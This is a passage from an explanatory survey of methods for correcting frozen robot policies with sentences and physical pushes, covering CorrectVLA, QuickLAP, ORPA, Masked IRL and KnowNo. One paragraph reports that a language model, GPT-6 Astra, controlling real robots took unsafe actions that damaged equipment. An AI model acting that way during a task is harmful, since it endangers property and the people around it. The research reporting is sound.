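threshold = the value that 90% of the predictions in harmful cases fall below

With 100 harmful cases, for example, the threshold would be just above the 90th-lowest prediction. If new situations resemble those cases, the robot will use harmful words in at most about 10% of the situations where they would do harm. In simulation, the rate fell from 38.9%, with a threshold of zero, to 9.3%. On a real arm, it fell from 61.1% to 2.2%. The share of simulated cases where the new words would help and the robot used them fell only slightly, from 70.2% to 67.8%.

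The full system improved success by 24.7% in simulation and 65.0% on the real arm in familiar settings. No person gave corrections in these tests, but the same method could rephrase an owner's correction in words the policy handles well, or warn that no wording is likely to work. The guarantee might not hold for an owner's corrections, because they may differ from the cases used to set the threshold.

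### Adding a learned adjustment to the actions

The remaining option is to let the frozen policy produce its usual action and then change the result. Muttaqien, Motoda and colleagues (2026), in *ORPA*, do this with a second, much smaller network:

final actions = policy's actions + learned adjustment

After a failed attempt, a person chooses feedback from a short list, such as "too left" or "too high", or gives the direction and size of the error as numbers. The small network receives this feedback along with the camera images, the robot's joint positions and the policy's planned actions, so the adjustment for "too left" can be large while the arm is approaching an object and small while it is placing one. A fixed rule, such as "move 2 centimetres right", would make the same adjustment in both cases.

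Muttaqien and colleagues created the training data automatically by shifting the object in successful demonstrations and labelling each shift with the matching phrase. In simulated tests with induced errors, the frozen policy succeeded 60% of the time at passing a cube between two grippers. ORPA raised this to 92.3% with phrases and 91.7% with numbers, while fixed rules reached 81% and 76%. On a harder insertion task, ORPA raised success from 60% to 80.3% with phrases and 84.7% with numbers. Numbers added surprisingly little, perhaps because the network could estimate the size of the error from the images.

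The real-robot results are much weaker evidence. Scores on three tasks rose by 0.03 each, for example from 0.83 to 0.86, where 1 means every attempt succeeded. Over 30 trials, that is about one extra success per task. The researchers also ran the original policy without induced failures, so the scores don't show how many failures ORPA repaired.

ORPA is a reasonable choice for a production line where the same few spatial errors recur and an operator is standing by. Its vocabulary has no phrases for speed or named objects, so it doesn't cover the vase sentence.

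### Which failures a sentence can reach

CorrectVLA, a system by Kwon and colleagues, has no adjustment network to train. Before building it, they examined how frozen policies fail. They took two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5, both fine-tuned on 40 simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, and ran them on 90 other LIBERO tasks. One person then assigned the failures for each instruction to one of four modes.

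| Failure mode | Example | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Told to take the middle bowl in a row, the robot takes the one in the middle of the image | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Asked for the milk, the robot takes a can | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | The robot reaches the right object but pushes too weakly or stops too high | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | The robot finishes the first part and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

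The percentages are shares of the instructions that failed at least once, which was 73 instructions for OpenVLA-OFT and 60 for π0.5. The proportions are very similar for the two models, perhaps partly because both trained on the same 40 tasks.

The robot already has the right target and plan only in execution misalignment. A small push on the gripper can fix a grasp that is 2 centimetres too high, but it can't convey "the other bowl". Such pushes therefore couldn't have fixed more than 70% of the failing instructions, whatever the correction said. An owner facing one of those failures needs a system that can change the target or the plan.

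### From a sentence to a timed push

To correct a task, a person watches one failed attempt and writes a sentence. GPT-5 mini splits it into clauses and turns each into four items: the dimension of movement, the direction, the size and the time window. "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds" becomes

(vertical, negative, more, 1.0–2.0 s)

The program has three size words. "Slightly" means 0.3 to 0.5 of the largest step the controller allows, "more" means 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" means 0.8 to 1.0. GPT-5 mini picks a number w within the range and gives it the sign of the direction. The bias on dimension d at time t is then

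δ_d(t) = Σₖ wₖ × φₖ(t)

where the sum covers the clauses that concern that dimension. The function φ rises from 0 at the start of the window to 1 and falls back to 0 at the end, so the push begins and ends gently. The robot performs the policy's action plus δ. Outside the window, the policy acts entirely alone.

Suppose, for example, that w is −0.6, the largest step corresponds to 10 centimetres per second, and φ is a triangle. The downward push then peaks at 6 centimetres per second and averages 3 over the one-second window, so the gripper ends up about 3 centimetres lower. Doubling the window would double the distance. The policy also responds to the new camera images, so it may cancel part of the push or build on it.

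The push only has to bring the gripper to a position from which the policy can finish the task. In one simulated task, π0.5 got stuck at a drawer until time ran out when it wasn't pushed. With a downward push in the first half-second, it put the bowl in the drawer by itself.

### What the pushes repaired

The policy failed 139 of 2,000 attempts on the 40 familiar tasks. Replaying each task's correction from the same starting positions recovered 65 of these failures and raised success from 93.1% to 96.3%. On the 90 unfamiliar tasks, replaying corrections recovered 33 of 328 failures and raised success from 27.1% to 34.4%. Most of those 328 failures were of kinds a push can't fix. The 33 recovered were about half of the failures due to execution misalignment, and they came from corrections to only four instructions.

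The simulation replayed corrections only after a failure, so these figures leave out any successes that a correction would have spoiled. The researchers checked this on one familiar task, in which the robot puts a mug in a microwave and closes the door. Across all 50 attempts, the correction rescued 5 of 9 failures and broke 8 of 41 successes, a net loss of 3. Their formula for the gain weighs the two effects:

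gain = failure rate × share rescued − success rate × share broken

For the microwave, this is 9/50 × 5/9 − 41/50 × 8/41 = −0.06, or 6 percentage points fewer successes.

Even these numbers are hard to interpret, because the policy's actions are partly random and a second run from the same position can end differently without any correction. If the starting position made no difference, reruns without a correction would succeed 82% of the time. They would recover about 7 of the 9 failures, and about 7 of the 41 successes would fail. The microwave correction may therefore have done nothing useful. Kwon and colleagues didn't include uncorrected reruns as a comparison, so some of the 65 recoveries could also be luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for the drawer task, where the policy kept failing in the same way and the correction recovered 9 of 10 failures.

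The results on a real xArm7 are more convincing. π0.5 succeeded in 95% of pick-and-place attempts until the researchers moved the robot's base. They tested each condition in three runs of ten trials and wrote one correction for each run that was failing.

| Task after moving the base | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar object, first condition | 10/30 | 30/30 |
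| Pick and place, familiar object, second condition | 10/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick and place, new object | 2/30 | 24/30 |
| Folding a shirt | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Stacking boxes | 0/30 | 0/30 |

Each correction took 40 to 80 seconds to write, far less time than collecting demonstrations and retraining would take. But moving the base is close to an ideal case, because it makes the gripper miss by a similar amount every time. A constant offset might have worked as well, and the paper doesn't compare one with the corrections. The two long tasks failed because the robot completed at most one step. This is a planning failure, which a push shouldn't fix according to the taxonomy.

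The taxonomy depends on one annotator's judgement. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, and they knew roughly how far "more" would move the arm. An ordinary owner would probably need several tries, though no user study tested this.

CorrectVLA is therefore worth trying when a frozen policy goes to the right object but misses in the same way at the same moment on each attempt. Watching several attempts before writing a correction is sensible, because the correction recovered the smallest share of failures in the simulated task of closing a top drawer, where each failure was different. If the robot starts failing on attempts that used to succeed, the push is probably too large or too late for some starting positions. The policy never learns from the correction, so a new table height requires a new correction.

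### Whether a model could write the correction

Kwon and colleagues also gave GPT-5 mini the videos of the failures and asked it for the same four items. With up to ten attempts per failure, it recovered none. They conclude that people contribute a sense of how large the miss was and when it happened. In ARCHITECT, human corrections also did better than model-written ones. But Kwon and colleagues compared only one small model, given a simple prompt, with people who had designed the system.

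They doubt that a stronger model alone would close the gap, and cite an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Astra control a simulated two-armed robot directly, choosing each gripper position from camera images. Across the 42 tasks of the RoboDojo benchmark, Astra succeeded in 22.5% of attempts on average, ahead of all 40 published robot policies. On open-ended tasks, such as sorting objects according to a spoken description, it succeeded 31% of the time and the best-ranked published policy about 2%. But on precision tasks, Astra succeeded 4% of the time and that policy 17%.

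Astra often seemed to understand the task but got the lift height, approach angle or timing of a correction wrong. A CorrectVLA sentence has to supply these quantities. Zhang and colleagues caution that their tests can't separate poor physical knowledge from poor perception or an awkward control interface. They stopped testing on real robots after Astra's unsafe actions damaged equipment.

Newer results weaken the doubt about stronger models. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a real two-armed robot. The best earned 45% to 48% of the available points, mostly for partly finished tasks, and record scores doubled about every 54 days from July to October 2026. Two of the weaker models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, closed the gripper on nothing in 64% and 59% of their grasps, compared with 32% to 39% for three of the stronger ones. The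 stronger models were also better at allowing for a sagging arm or a misleading camera angle. Judging a miss from a video and writing a timed push is a different task, so these scores don't settle whether a current model could do it, but GPT-5 mini's zero is a poor basis for predicting the result.

Astra's strengths also suggest a way to divide the work. Most failures in the CorrectVLA taxonomy involved the wrong object or a misread instruction, and Astra does best on tasks that depend on understanding objects and instructions. A language model could choose the bowl and a trained policy could grasp it, with the owner correcting the last few centimetres. None of these papers tests that combination.

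## What words convey that a push does not, and how to combine the two

CorrectVLA turns a sentence into a small push on the gripper, but a person standing beside the robot can also push it directly. A push moves the arm at once and by a definite amount, but it doesn't convey the reason for the correction. A robot learning from the push can therefore easily learn the wrong thing, and words can prevent some of those mistakes.

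### From a push to new weights

*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues, 2017) gives a four-step calculation that lets a robot arm learn from a push in the middle of a task. The robot maximises a reward, so a higher weight on a feature makes it seek more of that feature.

1. The program turns the push into a complete path. It spreads the force along the planned path while keeping both ends fixed, which gives a smooth detour.
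2. It assumes that the detour is better than the plan by the person's own weights, and that people avoid large corrections because pushing takes effort:

P(detour | weights) ∝ exp(weights · features of detour − λ × ‖detour − plan‖²)

3. After an approximation, the logarithm of this probability depends on the weights only through weights · ΔΦ, where ΔΦ is the features of the detour minus the features of the plan.
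4. That quantity has no maximum, because doubling the weights can always double it. The program therefore also assumes that the right weights are probably close to the old ones, with variance α, and maximises

weights · ΔΦ − ‖weights − old weights‖² / 2α

Setting the slope to zero gives

new weights = old weights + α × ΔΦ

This is the learning rule given earlier for costs, with the sign reversed. If the person pushes the cup away from a laptop, the arm increases the weight on distance from the laptop and replans the rest of its path. It may then avoid a second laptop that it hasn't reached yet. In simulations by Losey and colleagues, a robot that learned this way needed fewer corrections than one that only bent its path in the direction of each push.

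Ten people tried the method on a real arm that carried a cup at a bad angle, too high above the table, or over a laptop. The study compared it with a robot that gave way to the push and then went back to its old plan. The learning robot needed significantly less force and less contact time, and people rated its understanding of the task 5.1 out of 7, against 1.7 for the other robot. They didn't find it more predictable. But each task had only one unknown weight, so the robot could not confuse one feature with another.

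### One push, several features

Suppose the driver of a semi-autonomous car turns the wheel to get away from traffic cones. The turn raises the car's clearance feature by 0.4, but it also moves the car off the middle of its lane, which lowers the lane-centring feature by 0.6. With α = 1, the rule adds 0.4 to the clearance weight and subtracts 0.6 from the lane-centring weight. From then on, the car will give cones more room but will also stray from its lane more readily on an empty road.

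Losey and colleagues simulated a person who tended to pull the cup towards their own body when they only meant to lower it. This person had to correct the robot during 5.2 time steps on average, partly to undo what earlier pushes had taught it. The average fell to 3.6 when the robot updated only the feature that had changed most. In a study with 12 people, this one-feature rule made fewer updates in the wrong direction and gave better final weights when two weights started out wrong. When only the weight on distance to the table was wrong, the one-feature rule learned that weight less accurately than the original rule did.

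In the cone example, the restricted rule would do more harm than the original. Lane-centring changed more than clearance did, so the car would lower the lane-centring weight by 0.6 and learn nothing about cones. If the robot has no feature for what the person meant, it can at best learn less from the push, as in Bobu and colleagues' method.

Learning from pushes alone is reasonable when few features can change together and the person is within reach of the robot. Problems usually show up when the person pushes to undo the effect of an earlier push, or has to reteach something the robot used to do well.

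### What words add

"Stay away from the cones" identifies the feature the driver meant. Abi Nader and colleagues, who developed QuickLAP, ran driving simulations in which words were used only to select which weights could change. This roughly halved the error in the learned weights on a road with a cone and a puddle, but reduced it by only 7% on a three-lane road with another car, so knowing the right feature isn't always enough.

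A speaker can also give a reason. "It might spill on the electronics" applies to a phone as well as a laptop, while a push away from the laptop could have many explanations. GIFT's results suggest that knowing the reason helps. GPT-4o had to infer this kind of intent in GIFT, but a speaker can simply state it.

Conditions are hard to convey by pushing, but a person can state one in a single sentence, such as "Keep it level when it is full." To learn this condition from pushes, the robot would need to see the person correct a tilted full cup and leave a tilted empty one alone, and it would have to treat the missing correction as information. Guessing the condition is also risky because people's preferences can differ, as they did about a switched-off stove.

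A single push can convey a preference but not a prohibition, because the learning rule can only change a weight, which the planner may still trade off against other weights. A spoken objection can put a whole rug off limits, as in the system of Santos and colleagues, but pushing the robot off the rug doesn't show where the rug ends.

Words can refer to objects that aren't present. If the room contains no laptop, a push doesn't change the robot's distance to one, so the laptop entry in ΔΦ is zero and its weight doesn't change. What the robot learns from a push can apply to a second table or obstacle if the robot already has a feature for that kind of object, but not to a kind of object it hasn't encountered. FLEX could broaden "laptop" to "electronics" after receiving a sentence.

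Finally, a speaker can say how widely a correction applies, with words like "always" or "just this once". Bajcsy and colleagues left open when a robot should reuse weights learned from pushes in another task. Chen and colleagues designed their cup-and-box study to test whether verbal corrections carry over, by switching the corrections and the stored skills on and off separately. But Claude set how widely each lesson applied, and they didn't test whether people could do this themselves.

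### What a push adds

A push gives a direction and a distance in the robot's own space, so nobody has to define "a bit". Felix Yanwei Wang of MIT, who works on steering trained policies, told MIT News in *Robotic helper making mistakes?* that nudging is the most direct way to show intent. Even pointing at an object in a camera image loses information, because the image is flat and the robot moves in three dimensions.

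A push also takes effect immediately. In QuickLAP's user studies, recording the speech, transcribing it and querying GPT-4o twice took about 3 to 6 seconds. By then, the arm would probably have passed the vase. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that faster on-device models could bring the delay below a second, although the person would still need time to finish the sentence.

A push's precision has limits. The push determines how far the arm moves, but an engineer sets α, which determines how much the weights change in response. People also push inaccurately, particularly on an arm with seven joints, where it is easy to tilt a cup while moving it sideways. Pushes may also depend on one another. If someone lifts the arm before it reaches a laptop and lowers it afterwards, the two pushes taken separately look like a change of mind about height. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical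 Corrections* (2021) argues that treating each push as independent discards this kind of information.

The natural way to show "slow down near the vase" by hand is to hold the arm back as it passes. But the method of Bajcsy and colleagues treats a push as a change in the shape of the path, and they acknowledge that preferences about timing would need a different approach. A better system might use the sentence to determine where to slow down and the physical correction to determine how fast to move there.

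### How QuickLAP combines the two

QuickLAP takes a push and a sentence given at the same time and updates the reward weights once. It sends GPT-4o two queries. The first contains the sentence and how much the push changed each feature. GPT-4o returns an attention mask, with a 1 for every feature the sentence concerns and a 0 for the others. It answers the second query with a proposed shift μ for each weight and a confidence m between 0 and 1.

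The mask controls how firmly the old weight stays in place. This firmness is the prior precision, Λ:

Λ = 1 / [α × (mask + ε)]

where ε is a small number. The confidence controls σ², the variance of the language model's estimate:

σ² = k² × (1 − m)² / (m + ε′)²

Here k is a constant, and ε′ is another small number that prevents division by zero. High confidence gives a small variance. If d is the change in one weight, the program maximises

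d × ΔΦ − Λd²/2 − (μ − d)²/2σ²

The first term rewards agreement with the push, the second penalises moving away from the old weight and the third penalises disagreement with the language model. Setting the slope to zero gives the closed-form update:

d = (σ² × ΔΦ + μ) / (Λ × σ² + 1)

The calculation takes almost no time once GPT-4o has replied, because the program doesn't have to search for the answer.

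Suppose the driver turns the wheel and says "stay away from the cones". The numbers in this example are invented. For clearance, the mask is 1, the proposed shift is 1 and the language variance is 0.1. For lane-centring, the mask is 0, the proposed shift is 0 and the language variance is 10. With α = 1 and ε = 0.01, the prior precision is 0.99 for clearance and 100 for lane-centring.

clearance: d = (0.1 × 0.4 + 1) / (0.99 × 0.1 + 1) ≈ +0.95

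lane-centring: d = (10 × −0.6 + 0) / (100 × 10 + 1) ≈ −0.006

| What the robot learns from | Change in clearance weight | Change in lane-centring weight |
|---|---|---|
| Push alone | +0.40 | −0.60 |
| Push, updating only the feature that changed most | 0 | −0.60 |
| Push and mask, without the shift | +0.40 | −0.006 |
| Push and sentence | +0.95 | −0.006 |
| Push and a vaguer sentence (variance of 10 for clearance) | +0.46 | −0.006 |

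The mask protects the lane-centring weight, and the shift accounts for most of the extra clearance. With a clear sentence, the push contributes less than 0.04 of the 0.95, so GPT-4o chooses the feature and also sets nearly all of the amount. If the sentence is vague, the outcome moves back towards the result the push alone would have produced.

The push still affects GPT-4o's answer, because the queries include the feature changes. The program also caps each shift at five times the amount by which the push changed the feature. In this example the cap is 2, so it has no effect. But if the driver adds "and keep out of puddles" on a dry road, the puddle feature hasn't changed, so its cap is zero and its weight stays the same. QuickLAP therefore can't use what the driver says about things that aren't there.

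The mask can itself cause a failure if GPT-4o leaves out a feature the driver meant. In the published settings ε is one millionth, which gives an unmarked feature a precision of a million and practically freezes its weight, so even a much harder push won't help. If a driver keeps making the same correction without lasting effect, an engineer can print the mask to check whether the feature is missing.

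The published prompt also asks for a shift between 0 and 6 in one line and a change with a direction in another. A model that followed the first line literally couldn't lower a weight in response to "you can go closer to the cones". The simulated drivers only asked for more caution, so those tests wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### QuickLAP in simulation and with drivers

Abi Nader and colleagues tested QuickLAP on a simulated arm that had to go around a block and on a simulated car on four roads. They scaled the learned and true weights, then measured the squared error between them.

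| Scene | Push alone | Push and mask | QuickLAP | Reduction from push alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm avoiding a block | 0.102 | 0.100 | 0.044 | 56% |
| Two lanes, one cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Two lanes, cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

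QuickLAP had the lowest error of the three methods in every scene, but the reduction of over 70% reported in the paper's abstract holds only for the two simplest roads. QuickLAP also worked well with vague language. Its average error was 0.17 for "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.28 for "Be careful", compared with 0.51 for the push alone.

A version called Language Only did just as well in these simulations, with errors of 0.043 for the arm and 0.202 on the four-lane road. It leaves the push out of the update formula, but GPT-4o still receives information about how the push changed each feature. When the researchers removed that information too, GPT-4o could no longer identify what "Careful!" referred to, and the errors rose. The simulations therefore show that giving a language model information about the push helps, but they give little reason to put the push into the formula as well.

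In a user study, 15 non-experts drove a simulated car with a real steering wheel. Each participant watched the desired driving, tried to teach it using three systems (push-only, Language Only and QuickLAP) in varying order, and then watched the result. QuickLAP had significantly lower error than either alternative, and participants ranked it above both. They also found it more understandable and more collaborative than the push-only system, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

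The simulated sentences had matched the car's features, but real drivers said things like "move to the right lane", and the car had no feature for being in a particular lane. GPT-4o's confidence should be low in such cases, which makes the formula rely more on the steering. When one driver said "stay away" but mistakenly steered towards the obstacle, the confidence weighting kept the car from learning to approach it.

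The study had only fifteen participants, and the researchers chose the goal for all of them, but it is still the best evidence here for combining the two channels because participants spoke in their own way. QuickLAP suits a person who already has a hand on the controls and whose corrections change several known features at once. It wouldn't handle the vase sentence, since its speed feature measures how close the car is to a target speed wherever it is driving. Even the paper's own example, "slow down near schools", would need a new feature.

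### Pairing sentences with demonstrations

A complete demonstration can be as ambiguous as a push. If somebody guides the arm along a curve that passes close to them and far from a laptop, they may care about either distance, or about neither. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek et al., 2025) pairs each demonstration with a sentence to narrow down the possibilities. Like ALGAE and FLEX, it uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

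The sentence may be incomplete. When a person says only "Stay away", GPT-5 compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points. If the demonstration bends around the laptop, GPT-5 rewrites the sentence as "Stay away from the laptop". GPT-4o then marks which of the 19 numbers describing the scene are relevant, such as the coordinates of the gripper and the laptop.

A neural network learns the reward from the demonstrations and the sentences, with an added penalty:

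penalty = Σ |reward(scene with number j randomly changed) − reward(scene)|

The sum covers every number j that GPT-4o left unmarked. It discourages the network from using those numbers but doesn't remove them. When the researchers deleted them instead, GPT-4o's mistakes did much more damage. From clear sentences, GPT-4o marked everything relevant, but about a fifth of what it marked was irrelevant. From incomplete sentences, nearly half of what it marked was irrelevant, and GPT-5's rewriting reduced this to about 30%. QuickLAP's nearly frozen weights are closer to deletion than to a penalty, so a softer mask might help there too.

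In simulation, a network trained without masks needed 4.7 times as many demonstrations on average to predict people's preferences equally well. The researchers then used demonstrations from two experts who guided a real Franka arm, and measured how far the path chosen using the learned reward fell short of the best one available. GPT-4o's masks reduced this shortfall by 44.8%, and perfect masks by 59.4%.

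GPT-5's rewritten sentences included the right meaning 76.4% of the time, compared with about 40% for guessing with three possible objects and two possible directions. But each preference concerned only one object. A demonstration that avoids both a laptop and a person would be harder to interpret.

Masked IRL has to learn from many people's preferences before it is useful. In the main simulation, it trained on 40 preferences with up to ten demonstrations each. It therefore suits a manufacturer preparing a robot for sale more than an owner making a correction on the spot. The vase sentence would pose another problem, because the 19 input numbers don't include speed.

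### Nudging a trained policy

People can also push a robot whose policy has no weights for features. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions*, steer a frozen policy with a click on the camera picture, a sketched path or a nudge. For a nudge, the program replaces the first few steps of the policy's plan with the movement the person made:

new plan = [steps from the nudge, steps the policy plans from there]

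If the policy has learned to pick up either of two bowls, nudging the gripper towards the second bowl may be enough to make it choose that one. The person may need to nudge more than once, and nudging won't work for a bowl the policy can't pick up.

A nudge can also leave the robot in a position unlike any in its training data. In a simulated maze, the researchers replaced the start of the path with part of a user's sketch, which has the same effect as a nudge. The share of paths that hit a wall rose from 16% to 35% for one type of policy, but only from 1% to 2% for a diffusion policy, which generates a path by repeatedly refining random noise. Anyone who lets people nudge a policy should first check how well it recovers from unfamiliar positions.

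Steering too strongly causes a similar problem. In a simulated block-stacking task, the strongest steering made the robot go for the block the user wanted in 86% of trials, but the robot handled a block successfully in only 15%. When the steering was switched off partway through the refinement, the robot still went for the right block in 83% of trials, handled a block successfully in 84%, and did both in 67%.

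The method that worked best in the maze repeats each refinement several times while pulling the path towards the sketch. This favours paths that are both close to the sketch and plausible under the policy. It cut the average distance to the sketch from 0.28 to 0.12, while collisions stayed at 1%. MIT News reports that the framework's success rate was 21% higher than that of an alternative without human input.

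Newer work extends the idea to other kinds of policy. Some vision-language-action models produce a movement as a sequence of discrete symbols. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) inserts symbols derived from the user's input into that sequence and lets the model complete the rest. These nudges affect only the current run. *FlowCorrect* (2026) produces lasting changes by training a small add-on module on occasional corrections while keeping the original policy frozen. It is best suited to near misses, where the gripper needs to move only slightly. None of these methods records why the person intervened, so a nudge away from the vase changes the robot's movement without giving it a rule about vases.

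### Whether words can say how much

The evidence only roughly supports a split in which words convey what a correction is about and pushes convey how much to change. In QuickLAP, a clear sentence determines most of the amount of change. In Masked IRL, the movement can convey what the correction is about, as when a curved path shows that "Stay away" refers to the laptop.

CorrectVLA is the strongest counterexample because its users state amounts and times without touching the robot. Kwon and colleagues report that most tasks succeeded with the first correction they wrote, and that later attempts adjusted the size or direction.

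That success depended on the researchers being able to read the timing off a video, having calibrated the size words themselves, and needing only an approximate push. An owner speaking to a moving arm has no clock to read and may not know how large a change "more" will produce. A push avoids both problems if the owner can reach the arm.

Words can therefore convey useful amounts when the system has calibrated its vocabulary and the task tolerates some error. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the robot choose what to ask for based on the type of failure. If it reached for the right bowl and missed, it needs to know how far to adjust, which a nudge or a calibrated phrase can convey. If it reached for the wrong bowl, it needs a new target, and naming the right bowl is usually the quickest way to provide one.

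## Ambiguous, mistaken and wrongly grounded corrections

A correction that names a bowl works only if the name fits one bowl, the robot finds that bowl, and it is the one the owner needs. Each of these conditions can fail separately. An ambiguous correction has more than one reasonable reading. In a grounding error, the sentence is clear but the robot links it to the wrong object, place or direction. A mistaken speaker says something clear that isn't true. Any of these can send the arm to the same wrong place, but the remedies differ. For example, a better camera won't reveal whose left the owner meant. Asking the owner could settle that, but it won't help when the owner is confidently wrong.

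### Telling the problems apart

Short corrections leave a lot open.

| What is unclear | Correction | Possible readings | Wrong motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which object | "Slow down near the vase", with two vases in the room | The blue one or the white one | The arm slows beside the wrong vase |
| Whose left | "Move it to the left" | The speaker's left or the robot's | The cup moves towards the vase |
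| How much | "Slower" | 0.4 m/s or 0.1 m/s | The arm is still too fast, or it crawls |
| From when until when | "Slow down", said just before the vase | Until the arm has passed it, or for the whole trip | The arm crawls along the empty end of the sideboard |
| This time or always | "Go round the other way" | Today, while guests are here, or every day | The arm takes a pointless detour tomorrow |
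| Preference or prohibition | "Keep away from the vase" | If convenient, or whatever the cost | The arm passes close to the vase to save time |

A follow-up remark can also leave unclear whether it applies to the original path or the edited one. *PARAssist* (2026) classifies ambiguities in requests to service robots by whether the object, the place or direction, or the type of help is unclear. Its categories don't include how long a change should last or how strict it should be, which both matter for any correction that a robot stores.

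A grounding error occurs if, for example, the room has only one vase but the detector draws its box around a tall jug. The arm then slows beside the jug and passes the vase at full speed. Errors can also occur before detection, as when speech software transcribed "cone" as "coin" in QuickLAP, or after it, as when a network places the region "behind the vase" in front of the vase.

A speaker might mistakenly say "the saltshaker is in the cabinet" when it is in the drawer. The robot then turns away from the drawer, opens the cabinet and doesn't find the saltshaker. People can also misjudge the robot's motion. To someone on a sofa, an arm that will clear a vase by 20 centimetres may look about to hit it.

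An engineer can tell these problems apart by first asking two people who were in the room what the correction meant. If they disagree, the correction was ambiguous. If they agree, the engineer can compare their answer with the robot's log, which should contain the transcript, the box around the object and the chosen direction. A mismatch is a grounding error. If the log matches and the result is still wrong, the speaker was probably mistaken, or said "left" and meant "right".

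Automatic tests distinguish these problems less reliably. *PARAssist* describes a test that shuffles the list of objects in the scene and checks whether a language model still chooses the same action. If the action changes, the sentence may be ambiguous, or the model may be bad at grounding a clear sentence.

### Why would someone say this now?

Suppose the arm passes the blue vase at half a metre per second and moves much more slowly past the white one. The owner then says "slow down near the vase". The words could refer to either vase, but the owner almost certainly means the blue one, because the arm already moved slowly past the white one. This is pragmatic inference, in which the listener works out what a speaker means by considering why they would choose those words in that situation.

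Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, turned it into a formula for learning preferences. A program considers many possible sets of preferences and updates their probabilities after each remark:

P(preferences | remark, options) ∝ P(remark | preferences, options) × P(preferences)

The options are the things the listener could do now. The speaker may want to get the best option chosen, or to describe their preferences for later, so the model mixes the two aims:

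P(remark | preferences, options) = α × P_action + (1 − α) × P_reward

P_action is the probability that someone with these preferences would use the remark to point to the best option. For each option, the program multiplies the chance that the speaker wants it by the chance that they would refer to it this way, then adds up the results. P_reward is the probability that they would use the remark to describe their preferences. α is how much the speaker cares about the present choice compared with future ones.

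As a made-up example, the arm can carry a cup along the front of the sideboard, close to a vase and a laptop, or along the back, clear of both. It takes the front route, and the owner says "take the route that avoids the vase". The owner might care about the vase, the laptop or both, and the program starts with these as equally likely. All three favour the back route, so the route alone reveals nothing. Mentioning the laptop would have identified that route just as well, so P_action is 0.5 in every row. With α = 0.5:

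| What the owner cares about | P_action | P_reward | Mixed | Probability after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vase only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| The laptop only | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

If every route tomorrow runs past one object or the other, the robot should take a route past the laptop. But the laptop still has a 0.53 probability of mattering, so the robot should avoid it too when that is easy. With α = 1, the three probabilities would have stayed equal.

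Lin and colleagues tested the model on booking flights. People described the flight they wanted from sets of three, and the program then picked their best flight from new sets. It was right 59.1% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. It scored 52.8% when it learned only from which flight the person meant, and 57.8% when it treated the remark only as a description of preferences. Most of the benefit therefore came from the words. The program encoded them with BERT, and newer language models would probably encode them better.

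A harder problem is that "the cheap JetBlue flight" may express a liking for JetBlue or may only identify the flight. "Near the vase" is ambiguous in the same way, because the owner may be worried about the vase or may be using it to point out a wobbly part of the sideboard. If the vase is only a landmark and somebody moves it, an arm that has learned to slow down near the vase will slow down in the wrong place.

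Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, studied remarks made after a learner had acted, which is closer to correcting a robot. Their program turns each remark into a sentiment score, positive for praise and negative for criticism, and fits the weights so that

sentiment ≈ Σᵢ targetᵢ × weightᵢ

The features a remark concerns, its targets, depend on the type of remark. "Good job" targets everything the learner just did. "Top left would have been better" targets the objects in that corner, and "yellow is bad" targets yellow. A bare "no!" would therefore count against every feature of the last motion, including those the owner liked.

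A pragmatic version also assumes that a neutral mention such as "pink circles" counts as praise and that features the teacher doesn't mention matter less. When people taught live in a game of collecting coloured shapes, this version averaged 42.8% of the maximum score, compared with 34.7% for the version without these assumptions and 44.3% for human learners.

Assuming that unmentioned features are unimportant would be risky for a robot that already works. The learner in the game started out knowing nothing, so a teacher's silence about triangles was evidence that triangles were unimportant. But if an owner corrects only the robot's speed, the tilt of the cup was presumably fine, so the robot should keep its weight on tilt unchanged rather than reduce it.

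### Deciding when to ask

Sometimes context isn't enough and the robot has to ask. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a system for deciding when to ask. It uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns a model's guesses into a set of answers that contains the right one at a chosen rate.

1. A language model lists four possible next steps, and the program adds "an option not listed here".
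2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. Beforehand, the researchers ran the same procedure on 400 example situations and labelled the right option in each. The score for an example is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right option.
4. For a success rate of 1 − ε, the program sorts the scores from low to high and takes the one at position (400 + 1) × (1 − ε), rounded up. This score is q.
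5. In a new situation, the program keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − q. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

With a target of 85%, q is the 341st score. Suppose it is 0.7, so the program keeps options with a probability of at least 0.3. The owner says "put it next to the vase", and the model gives 0.45 to the left side, 0.35 to the right, 0.12 to the front and less to the rest. The robot asks "left or right?" A fixed rule of acting on the most likely option would have put the cup on the left. (Ren and colleagues also adjust the target slightly, so that the guarantee holds for 99% of the example sets they might have drawn.)

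The guarantee holds even when the language model's probabilities are poor, but a worse model produces larger sets and more questions. In the kitchen tests, KnowNo asked for help in 67% of cases with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5, and it chose the right plan 87% of the time with either model.

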